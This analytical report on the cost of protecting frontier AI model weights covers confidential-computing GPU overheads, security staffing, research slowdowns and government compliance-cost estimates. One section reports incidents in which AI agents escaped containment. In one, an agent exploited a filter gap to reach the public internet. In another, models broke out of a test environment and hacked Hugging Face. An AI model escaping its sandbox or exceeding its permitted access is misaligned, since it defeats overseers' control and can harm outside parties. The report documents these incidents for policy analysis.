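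Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost of each exchange on a B200. Sending the GPU one command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 microseconds more. One widely used serving program, vLLM, sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

185 commands × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per step

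Protection lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, which cut the chip's throughput, the number of tokens it produces per second, by a third. Bundling the commands removes most of this slowdown. In a synthetic test, protection made a step take 2.4 times as long when the program sent commands one by one, but only 4 per cent longer when it sent them in one bundle.

A second slowdown comes from reading back each finished token. Serving software normally does this in the background while the GPU begins the next step, but in confidential mode the program has to wait. Moving the wait to a separate thread restores most of the speed.

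The software therefore matters more than the chip, and the measured overhead for the same generation of hardware ranges from almost nothing to more than a third. Two other teams tested single chips. Verma and Drean (2026) report their results in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, and Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report theirs for the older H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

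| Chip | Model and workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, 32 requests at once | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once | 21% by default, 9% after changing one setting | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Gemma 4 31B, unmodified software, 8 requests at once | 22% with short prompts, 11% with long | Verma and Drean |
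| H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |

The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for the two H100 tests, calculated as a share of the protected speed. Those percentages are the extra hardware a firm would need to make up the difference, and the table converts them to the share of throughput lost. Yin and Wang's B300 figures come mostly from single runs, which they consider good enough to show large effects but not small differences.

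Faster chips can lose a larger share of their performance, because the arithmetic speeds up while the protected link does not. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang saw a loss of about 10 per cent on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 per cent on the much faster B300. Older percentages, such as the 4 to 8 per cent losses that *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found on the H100, are therefore a poor guide to new hardware.

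Protection reduces throughput much more when whole models are moved in and out of a chip. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100 between several models and got 45 to 70 per cent more throughput without protection, which means protection reduced throughput by 31 to 41 per cent.

### Several chips and whole clusters

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so operators often split each layer's calculation across several GPUs, which combine their partial results after every layer. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 to 18 per cent less bandwidth between GPUs, and short messages took about four times as long.

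| Chips | Model and workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), tuned, long answers | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | Same model, tuned | About 3% with long answers, 14% with short | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300s, number not given | Qwen3.5 (397 billion), tuned | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6, unmodified software | 30–48% | Verma and Drean |
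| 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-weight model | 12%, or 19% with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B300s | Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B | 21–30% | Verma and Drean |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, which is near the top of its own range. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI services, so the high overheads they report for unmodified software go against their commercial interest. For a developer with skilled engineers, the tuned results are probably a better guide to serving costs.

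Training loses more performance on protected hardware. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of this loss to encrypted traffic between chips and regard it as a hardware limit. Verma and Drean doubt that encryption is the main cause of the delay in each exchange. The older Hopper chips leave the links between GPUs unencrypted, yet each exchange there took an extra 9 to 13 microseconds, compared with 10 to 15 on Blackwell. They suspect that fixed set-up work in NVIDIA's firmware causes the delay. If they are right, NVIDIA could reduce part of the loss, but its customers could do little about it.

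These 2026 measurements replace a much higher estimate of the slowdown. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training steps on four GPUs took an average of 8.7 times as long as without protection. NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers they needed, so they emulated the encryption with their own code.

None of the tests in the table covers traffic between servers, although a frontier training run uses many. A network card can normally write directly to a GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this on current systems, so data has to pass through the main processor at each end, at only about 10 gigabytes a second. The 10 to 12 per cent they measured for ordinary training on one server is therefore probably a minimum for a large cluster. Their tests also provide little evidence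 about runs lasting months, and Verma and Drean typically timed only 80 to 100 steps.

Newer equipment could help. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs inside one protected zone, so less traffic would have to leave it, but NVIDIA's product page gives no measurements. The TDISP standard would let network cards and GPUs exchange encrypted data directly, but the systems that Asad and Grunseid tested do not yet support it.

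The blogger elsiejang1 wrote in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (April 2026) that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip they run on, and that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. This is a problem for developers that use several makes of chip, such as Anthropic, which uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Keeping the weights off unprotected chips could cost such a developer far more than a slowdown on the protected ones.

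### Key stores, one-way links and rate caps

Confidential computing depends on keeping the decryption keys safe. Firms usually store these keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it. A data centre needs the modules mainly when models start up or keys change, so serving more tokens need not require more modules.

A data diode typically has a light transmitter at one end of a fibre and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. The sender gets no confirmation that data arrived, so it has to add error correction or send the data more than once. An AI service also has to return answers, and a diode pointing outwards could carry stolen weights as easily as text. The outgoing link therefore still needs a rate cap like the one in the SL5 standard. A slow physical link can enforce the cap cheaply.

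Diodes are among the proven technologies in RAND's inference design. Their prices depend on speed and certification, but the total would have to be large to noticeably raise the cost of a data centre. Every $10 million of such equipment adds about 0.26 per cent to the $3.85 billion data centre cost assumed for the building estimates.

No current AI chip can protect weights from a capable state. The SL5 standard's *Security Architecture Overview* calls for chips that resist physical tampering and isolate their own memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the main processor for part of that isolation. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. According to the standard, the features it calls for take years to develop, so developers can't order these chips for a site opening next year.

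Software that ties weights to approved machines is also at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration of one such system, from the company OPAQUE, used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

### From slowdown to dollars

If protection removes a share x of throughput, each chip does only 1 − x of its former work. The same output then needs 1/(1 − x) times the hardware, so:

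added hardware cost = fleet cost × x ÷ (1 − x)

Suppose that $3 billion of the $3.85 billion data centre goes on chips and servers.

| Throughput lost | Extra hardware | Added cost | Similar measured case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | $30 million | Best tuned results |
| 3% | 3.1% | $93 million | Tuned serving on eight B200s |
| 5% | 5.3% | $158 million | Middle of NVIDIA's range |
| 12% | 13.6% | $409 million | Training on eight B200s |
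| 35% | 53.8% | $1.6 billion | Unmodified serving software |

The shielded building added about $270 million to the cost of the same data centre. Protected chips would add more than that if they lost over about 8 per cent of their throughput and extra hardware had to make up the difference. If half the chips trained models at a 12 per cent loss and half served them at a 3 per cent loss, the extra hardware would cost about $250 million.

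The table leaves out the space, power and cooling for the extra machines. If the whole centre had to grow in proportion, a 12 per cent loss would cost $525 million. But a slowdown costs little while chips have spare capacity. When Yin and Wang limited incoming requests to a steady rate, the protected B300 delivered only 1.1 per cent less. If a firm already uses confidential computing to protect its customers' data, its cost should be left out of the incremental cost of a weight-security rule.

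Engineering time is an additional cost. Cutting the loss from 35 per cent to 1 per cent on this fleet is worth nearly $1.6 billion, enough to pay for a very large software team. NVIDIA has already adapted some public serving programs, but a developer with its own software would have to do similar work. Confidential mode also disables the GPU's detailed timing and profiling tools because they could leak data, which makes it harder for engineers to find the cause of a slowdown.

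The cost of failures is harder to estimate. Asad and Grunseid once recorded a 16 per cent loss on a workload whose real loss was 2 per cent, because earlier jobs had left the GPU in a bad state, which a reboot fixed. Their benchmarks exclude such runs, but the operator of a working fleet would have to detect and fix them. They also did not measure the time taken by start-up and attestation, which a protected server has to repeat after a restart.

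Reloading the weights can take much longer than attestation should take. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-weight model onto a protected B300 with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with their redesigned loader. A job that restarted every hour and took four extra minutes each time would lose nearly 7 per cent of its running time.

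## Company disclosures and expert testimony on staff and slower research

A protected data centre needs staff to run it, and its rules change how everyone else in the company works. The evidence on both comes from developers' own documents and from people who have worked on AI security. It includes a usable estimate of staff numbers, but the evidence on lost research speed is mostly confident opinion, with hardly any measurements.

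### How many people security takes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), its voluntary rules for limiting catastrophic risk, gives the clearest staffing figure. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 Security Standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to work on security or closely related tasks. The standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, many of the firm's own employees and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, so it is close to SL3 on RAND's scale.

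At a firm with 2,000 employees, the estimate comes to 100 to 200 people. If each costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total is $50 million to $100 million a year. The firm would spend as much on them in roughly three to five years as on the extra construction for a shielded 100-megawatt data centre.

The figure is a forecast rather than a headcount, and it could include engineers the firm would employ anyway, so it isn't an incremental cost. A smaller developer would probably need a higher percentage, because watching a network around the clock takes about as many people at a company of 500 as at one of 5,000.

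*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey, describes how quickly Anthropic's security team grew. Jeffrey was one of two part-time members of the team in 2022. By the time of the talk, it had a few dozen people and expected to double soon.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls that the company's staff maintain, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, a list of the only programs that may run on staff computers, and preliminary limits on how fast data can leave. The number of controls is a poor guide to cost, because different controls require different kinds of work. A list of approved programs takes effort mainly to set up and update, while a two-person rule takes a second person's time at every use.

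In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it gave no figure. The claim also applies to a narrower standard than the one Anthropic originally set. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3. Under that version, the standard no longer required protection against employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that so few employees could steal a model that they barely changed the risk. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on developers' safety practices, presumes that the company could not meet the old standard. It also objects that an outsider who hacks one of these employees gets the same access.

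Anthropic is much less confident about safeguards above ASL-3. It wrote that the ones it once planned for more capable models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Jeffrey guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but called the estimate poorly calibrated and did not break it down. The parts with some engineering evidence are shielding ($270 million) and extra chips for a mix of training and serving ($250 million), which together add about 14 per cent to the cost of a $3.85 billion data centre. Both of these estimates have gaps, and SL5 also needs research and development that no building budget includes. Still, it is hard to reach a third of the company's whole budget without a large allowance for such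 research or for lost work.

### Security targets at three companies

AI Lab Watch compared developers' security plans while Anthropic's 2025 policy was in force. The table combines AI Lab Watch's reading of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's plans with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Developer | Lower target | Highest target | Strength of the commitment |
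|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, close to SL3 | About SL4, as advice to the whole industry | Will keep ASL-3 or better; won't commit alone to the industry-wide advice |
| Google DeepMind | About SL2 | About SL4, once AI does nearly all AI research | Recommendations that may depend on what other developers do |
| OpenAI | "High" standard, which names no attackers; AI Lab Watch reads it as SL2 or slightly better | "Critical" standard, left for later | May adjust safeguards, under conditions, if a rival releases a similar system without them |

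None of the three policies sets SL5 as a target, so none includes a budget or staffing plan for it. The gap between what a company recommends and what it promises also matters for cost. Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs about SL4 security once a model can automate AI research. Its own plan for that stage consists of exploratory security projects, close monitoring of its internal work, tests of its safeguards and published risk reports.

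The schedule is tight even for the smaller plan. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements in its main security upgrade programme by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres to that programme because it is building more of its own.

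OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, so the restrictions would affect researchers before they affected customers.

OpenAI covers its legal duties in a document separate from its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. If Illinois auditors check only the legal framework, a company's more ambitious security goals could fall outside the audit, and failing to meet them would carry no penalty.

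### Where the time would go

Researchers at a frontier developer repeatedly come up with an idea, test it on a model and study the result. Strict security can slow this cycle or prevent some experiments.

Limiting who can use the newest model slows research most directly. Safety researchers may be affected more than their colleagues, since much of their work involves probing the strongest model available, retraining it and looking for holes in the systems that monitor it. The limits may also apply to AI agents. Anthropic increasingly relies on its models to write high-stakes code, and researchers without access to the latest model can neither study it nor use it to help with their work.

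Approval queues add waiting time. Suppose an experiment takes four days from set-up to analysis, and a security review adds one:

lost output = 1 − (4 ÷ 5) = 20 per cent

Researchers lose less output if they have a second project to work on while waiting for a review. The loss is larger when experiments are short, because a one-day review halves the output of someone who used to finish an experiment every day.

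Limits on exporting results would affect some fields much more than others. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, often record its internal signals. For a hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 values per layer, stored at two bytes each, a full recording takes 2 megabytes per token. A million tokens produce 2 terabytes, which would take about 185 days to leave an enclave capped at 1 megabit per second. Researchers would have to analyse the recording inside the enclave and export only a summary, but the draft SL5 standard bars interactive coding sessions in the enclave.

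Restricting information between teams can also slow research in less visible ways. When fewer people know about a problem, fewer can spot the answer, and two teams may unknowingly run the same experiment. Anthropic has begun to restrict some information in this way. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. It had previously committed to sharing them with all staff who had regular clearance. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change.

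A slowdown in people's work need not slow AI progress by the same amount. AI Lab Watch estimates that systems making employees ten times faster would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. If that relationship also held for a slowdown, then:

overall progress = (staff productivity)^0.48

A 20 per cent fall in productivity would then cut progress by about 10 per cent, and a 50 per cent fall would cut it by about 28 per cent. The exponent comes from one rough estimate about faster work. Rules that left chips idle would reduce progress more. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research, a 10 per cent loss of progress would cost about $1 billion a year, if the research is worth what is spent on it. That is nearly as much as the one-off premium for shielding four 100-megawatt data centres.

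### Who expects a large slowdown

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, accepts that security requires staff and equipment but considers lost time the main burden. Brundage argues that a company acting alone could not sustain a measure that slowed research or products by a hypothetical 50 per cent, or that drove researchers to a competitor. Brundage adds that most measures have far smaller effects, and that the disruption would come from introducing them all at once.

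In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, says that separating information as strictly as American secret programmes typically do "would incur prohibitive productivity costs". Thiergart also says that government clearances take too long for the industry, many key engineers are not American citizens, and few would move to a remote data centre. Thiergart knows the companies through the task force, which then had about 40 members from across the industry. The talk gives no percentage for the lost productivity, and Thiergart described its figures on company staff as informal.

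Thiergart and Jeffrey placed most leading developers at around SL2 to SL3 when they spoke, though Thiergart said the most advanced might have started on SL4. If they were right, hardly anyone in the industry had worked under SL5 conditions. People with government experience know how such rules affect an intelligence agency or a weapons programme, but those organisations don't usually retrain their main product every few months, as AI developers do.

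AI Lab Watch also expects SL5 to be very costly, mainly because it would slow development. It says a company cannot switch to SL5 as soon as the need arises, and that doing the work in less than a couple of years is "likely prohibitively expensive". The newsletter bases this on conversations with security specialists, so it may repeat the same expert opinions instead of adding independent evidence.

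A rushed change would probably cost more. Staff would face new approvals before anyone knew which ones block necessary work, and exceptions would accumulate. The company would also have to replace much of its outside software with in-house tools. New tools have had fewer users to find their flaws, and the extra engineers who write them are insiders who must also be vetted.

### The case for protecting weights and little else

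Brundage thinks a company can avoid much of the slowdown by focusing its security on the weights. Protecting most algorithmic secrets would mean restricting conversation, because an employee can pass one on in a sentence or two. The weights are easier to guard because the file is huge and few people need to handle it directly.

Staff would use the model much as customers do. They would send it requests and perhaps fine-tune it through an interface, while the weights stayed behind hardware that lets through only approved kinds of traffic. Brundage compares this with the private keys that secure internet commerce, which billions of people depend on every day but very few ever handle.

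This answers the objection about walls between teams, since researchers could still talk freely. It is less convincing for experiments that need a model's internal signals, which a text-only interface would not supply. Brundage also concedes that a rival can train a similar model on a protected model's answers, although that may not fully reproduce it.

Security could also become less of a burden with practice. Single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many systems, made companies safer and saved their employees time. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for shared tools, above all confidential computing and well-documented designs for secure interfaces, so that each developer need not invent its own. The recent benchmarks support part of this argument, since tuned software on protected chips lost only a few per cent of its serving performance, which is far from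 prohibitive.

### Preparing for SL5 without switching it on

Another reply is to accept that SL5 would slow research, but delay the slowdown until the models justify it. Thiergart's task force and AI Lab Watch both favor preparing now so that developers can switch to SL5 later. AI Lab Watch suggests starting with work that AI will not speed up much, because AI may later do much of the rest.

The approach replaces a permanent slowdown in research with a smaller loss of time to preparation. A few teams could try out the secure environment and report what breaks while everyone else carries on. But someone has to decide when to switch, and the most valuable model is also the one whose delay would hurt the company most. Tools that staff have never used at full scale may also fail when the company turns them on, so preparation has to include regular drills, which take time from research too.

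### OpenAI's halt in September 2026

OpenAI did interrupt its research, though for a different reason, after an AI agent in one of its training runs reached the public internet on 20 September 2026. The run was meant to use a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a machine can look up, and connected to a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October.

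Not all of the work stopped for the full 11 days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision to halt development came hours after a separate disclosure on Friday 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted about six days.

The pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The first followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that some training, including the largest planned reinforcement-learning runs, was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

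The September halt was for containment, which means keeping a model from acting outside its permitted environment. Nobody was trying to steal the weights, so the halt does not measure the cost of preventing theft, but it does give a sense of scale. If $3 billion worth of chips lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for 11 days wastes about $18 million. OpenAI could probably have reduced that waste by using many of its chips for other work. A delayed model release could cost far more.

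Containing AI agents and preventing weight theft also require some of the same equipment. A gap that lets an agent out may let a thief send out a copy of the weights too, and a properly isolated network would close it. If a weight-security rule led a company to build such a network, and this prevented an occasional halt, the savings would reduce the rule's incremental cost.

OpenAI responded to the July incident with a monitoring system that adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Such figures are rarely published. Making up for a 12 per cent loss of training speed on protected chips requires 13.6 per cent more hardware, so a company willing to pay for this monitoring might also accept confidential computing for its most sensitive runs. The same article reports that Anthropic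 saw no need to slow down.

### Measuring the slowdown

Anthropic has come closest to measuring how strict security affects research. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project, planned in February, to simulate the company's main work under extreme security and measure the effect on productivity. In May the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to free up staff for more immediate security upgrades. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

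By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity. It now plans to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". The update gives no figure for the slowdown. The team also put little effort into physical security, so escorts, searches and locked rooms would add to any slowdown it measures. The change of plan since May suggests that isolation looked more practical for serving models once engineers had tried to build it. Training and open-ended research are harder to isolate.

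Companies have some good reasons to keep such results private. Anthropic, for example, redacts its roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers. But selective disclosure also lets a company report successful upgrades and omit failed ones. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI has declined to share security incidents, and calls for results from tests in which hired experts try to break in. Without those results, outsiders cannot tell whether a low-cost control is effective.

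A staggered trial inside one developer could answer most of the question. The company would move similar research teams into the secure environment on randomly chosen dates, and compare them with teams still waiting to move:

slowdown = 1 − (experiments completed per week inside ÷ experiments completed per week outside)

The trial would also need to record hours spent waiting for approval, idle chip time, resignations and experiments that teams abandoned because of the rules. A count of completed experiments would miss the abandoned ones. The trial should run for several months, since people work slowest when rules are new. Some teams should have protection for the weights only, and others should also have restrictions on sharing information, to test Brundage's claim that guarding weights alone costs much less. The company could publish the percentages without describing its defences, and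 an outside assessor could check the records behind them.

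## Official forecasts of compliance cost

Governments often forecast what a new rule will cost the firms it covers. Officials rarely have measurements, so they multiply assumed hours of work by typical wages. California has done this for privacy rules, and the US Commerce Department has done it for AI reporting rules. There appears to be no official American estimate of what a frontier developer will pay to secure its weights or hire an independent auditor.

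### How officials build an estimate

The usual calculation is:

yearly cost = firms × times per year × (hours per task × cost per hour + purchases)

The hours are those of the firm's own staff. Purchases cover anything the firm buys in, such as software or an auditor's services.

The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 makes a convenient example. Every value in the table is an assumption.

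| Input | Assumed value | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 6 | Only a handful of firms are likely to pass both thresholds |
| Audits per year | 1 | The law requires one a year |
| Staff hours per audit | 4,000 | 100 controls, with a 40-hour week spent on each |
| Cost per staff hour | $250 | $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, over 2,000 hours |
| Auditor's fee | $1 million | A round number |

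The figure of 100 controls comes from Anthropic, which maintains more than 100 for its ASL-3 security standard. Each of the six firms would spend $1 million a year on staff and $1 million on the fee, for a combined $12 million a year. The next table varies one input at a time.

| Input changed | Low value | High value | Total for all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 800 (a day per control) | 16,000 (four weeks per control) | $7.2–30 million |
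| Auditor's fee | $500,000 | $3 million | $9–24 million |
| Developers covered | 4 | 10 | $8–20 million |
| Cost per hour | $100 | $400 | $8.4–15.6 million |

The number of staff hours affects the total most because its plausible range is so wide. Nobody has yet been through an Illinois audit, so an official would have to guess the number. The hourly cost of staff, which an official can look up in wage statistics, affects the total least.

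### California's privacy rules

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines two sets of official estimates. It was written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets. The first set of estimates covers new rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act. These rules require some businesses to assess the risks of handling personal data, and to let people opt out of automated decisions on matters such as loans and jobs. Neither requirement deals with model weights, but other states have put similar ones in AI bills.

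After talking to people in industry, California's economists estimated that the risk assessments would take each business 120 hours in the first year. They priced each hour at $56.40, the average of the wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). That average is right only if the three groups share the work equally. Each business would spend $6,768 at that rate, or about $12,000 if lawyers did all the work.

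The economists did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the Act would have to do an assessment. They tried 25, 50 and 100 per cent, which gave first-year totals of $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and averaged the three to get $207 million. Rinehart objects that the estimate should include every business because the rule is meant for all of them, but the rule applies only where a business's handling of data poses a significant risk.

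Rinehart's complaint about wages is stronger. A small business without compliance staff would have to hire a consultant, and at a market rate of $148 an hour the same assessment would cost $17,760. Frontier developers employ their own lawyers and security engineers, but pay them far more than the official wage.

The estimate for the automated-decision rule was higher, at 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. Cybersecurity audits were the largest item in the package, at nearly ten times the cost of the risk assessments. They account for $2.0 billion of a first-year total of about $3.4 billion.

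California's economists expected the audits, the assessments and the automated-decision rule to cost between 15 and 30 per cent as much in later years as in the first. A business whose systems change little can reuse most of last year's paperwork, but a frontier developer probably can't, because it trains new models and changes its defences within the year. The example above therefore assumes no fall in cost.

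### The Commerce Department's survey

The second set of estimates concerns frontier AI more directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies with advanced AI models or very large computing clusters report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies, and that the rule would cover "between zero and 15 companies".

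Rinehart divides the official total of 5,000 hours among 15 companies, which gives about 333 hours each. If there were only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. The Bureau did not convert the hours into dollars.

Industry groups, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the Bureau that its estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, suggested that a company could spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $250 an hour, that is roughly 2,300 to 3,300 hours, or seven to ten times the estimated 333 hours per company. Pundi X helps shops take crypto payments, so its business gives it no obvious insight into the compliance work.

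### Three chatbots as compliance officers

Rinehart then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies under these rules and to estimate the hours needed.

| Rule and period | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
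| Commerce survey, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Most of the chatbots' estimates are higher than the official ones, and Rinehart concludes that governments may systematically underestimate the burden. The first-year results are more mixed. ChatGPT's estimates were below the official figure for the Commerce survey and mostly below the official figures for automated decisions, while Grok's estimate for the survey was only 14 per cent above. For later years, all three chatbots' estimates for California's rules were higher than the state's.

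Agreement among chatbots is weak evidence, however. Their estimates aren't based on filling in the forms or timing anyone who has. They were trained on overlapping text, so three similar answers may repeat the same source, which could be an industry complaint or a consultant's sales page. The wording of the request also matters, since a compliance officer has reason to list every task that might be needed. On the Commerce survey, where the chatbots answered the same question, the highest figure was four times the lowest.

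Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues that used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. Those researchers gave the models interviews with each person and measured how well the simulated answers matched the real ones. Rinehart had no interviews with compliance officers and no records of actual hours to check the estimates against. A more capable chatbot would face the same problem until companies released such records. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them only as a gut check.

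The article also converts the hours into ten-year costs. These totals look about ten times too high, though the estimates in hours are unaffected. California puts the cost of risk assessments at $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. At Rinehart's 2 per cent discount rate, the ten-year total is roughly $450 million to $700 million, but the article gives $4 billion to $7 billion. Its total for automated decisions, $18 billion to $28 billion, is too high by the same factor.

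### What the legislatures' analysts counted

California's legislature has considered several bills on auditing AI developers. Its fiscal analyses estimate what a bill would cost the state, so they can include the salaries of eight officials but omit what developers would spend.

The closest match to the Illinois law is the earlier version of SB 53 that required a yearly audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the committee added the audit in July 2025 and delayed it until 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also added a revenue threshold, then set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups.

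A month later, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated what the bill would cost the state. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and some consultants. The analysis also gives $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster and about $1,000 for each hour of court time. It doesn't estimate what the audit or anything else in the bill would cost developers. Legislators later removed the audit and sent incident reports to a different agency, so the state estimates are for a version of the bill that never became law.

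The earlier SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits from 2026. Opponents quoted in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a collection of the bill's texts and official analyses, wrote that the bill would impose "significant costs" on responsible developers, but they gave no amount.

Other proposals would have the state supervise the assessors or the developers more directly:

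| Proposal | Estimated public cost | Main purpose of the spending |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | $5–10 million a year | Enrolling AI auditors and taking reports of misconduct |
| California SB 813, earlier version | Probably tens of millions of dollars | A standards commission, with staff and outside experts |
| Proposed California ballot measure | Tens of millions of dollars a year | A commission to regulate frontier AI companies |
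| Virginia study | $25,000, once | Examining whether to recognise independent verification bodies |

The first figure comes from the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) and the last from the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. In January, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed the Justice Department's cost as unknown but potentially significant. The later estimate of tens of millions of dollars was for a version with a new commission. The legislature then dropped the commission and gave a smaller job to an existing agency, which has until 2028 to set criteria for recognising assessors. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the fiscal comments in the Assembly's analysis of that version say only "Unknown". The California Chamber of Commerce warned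 that separate state criteria would raise compliance costs, but gave no figure.

California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected fees, yearly charges and penalties on companies to cover most of the ballot measure's public cost. The yearly charge could reach 0.5 per cent of a company's revenue from California. A developer with $500 million of such revenue would pay up to $2.5 million, more than the $2 million assumed above for its audit. The Office warned that companies might move or change their investments, but it did not estimate their compliance costs.

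Illinois and New York will pass their public costs on to large developers, so those costs help estimate one part of a developer's bill. If Illinois spent $2 million a year, as California's Justice Department expected to, and split it equally among six large developers, each would pay about $333,000 a year. If the agency cost $30 million a year, each would pay $5 million.

There appears to be no published official estimate of what the Illinois audit will cost developers. New York may produce the first relevant figure, because the office in charge of the RAISE Act can write rules, and the state's agencies normally have to estimate what new rules will cost the firms they cover.

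### European figures

The European Commission published cost estimates with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. It expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or scores exams.

These figures do not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which the EU's legislators added during later negotiations. There is also no sensible way to scale them up, because they are not based on the work of protecting weights from theft. A fixed cost of €7,000 would be trivial for a frontier developer. That amount is about 4 per cent of the system's value, and 4 per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4 is about $3 million.

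### Where forecasts go wrong

Official estimates of paperwork can be badly wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 such estimates by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that 76 of the estimates never converted hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on the judgement of individual analysts, and their internal reviews missed large errors. Forecasts for other industries are a better test because they can be compared with what firms later spent.

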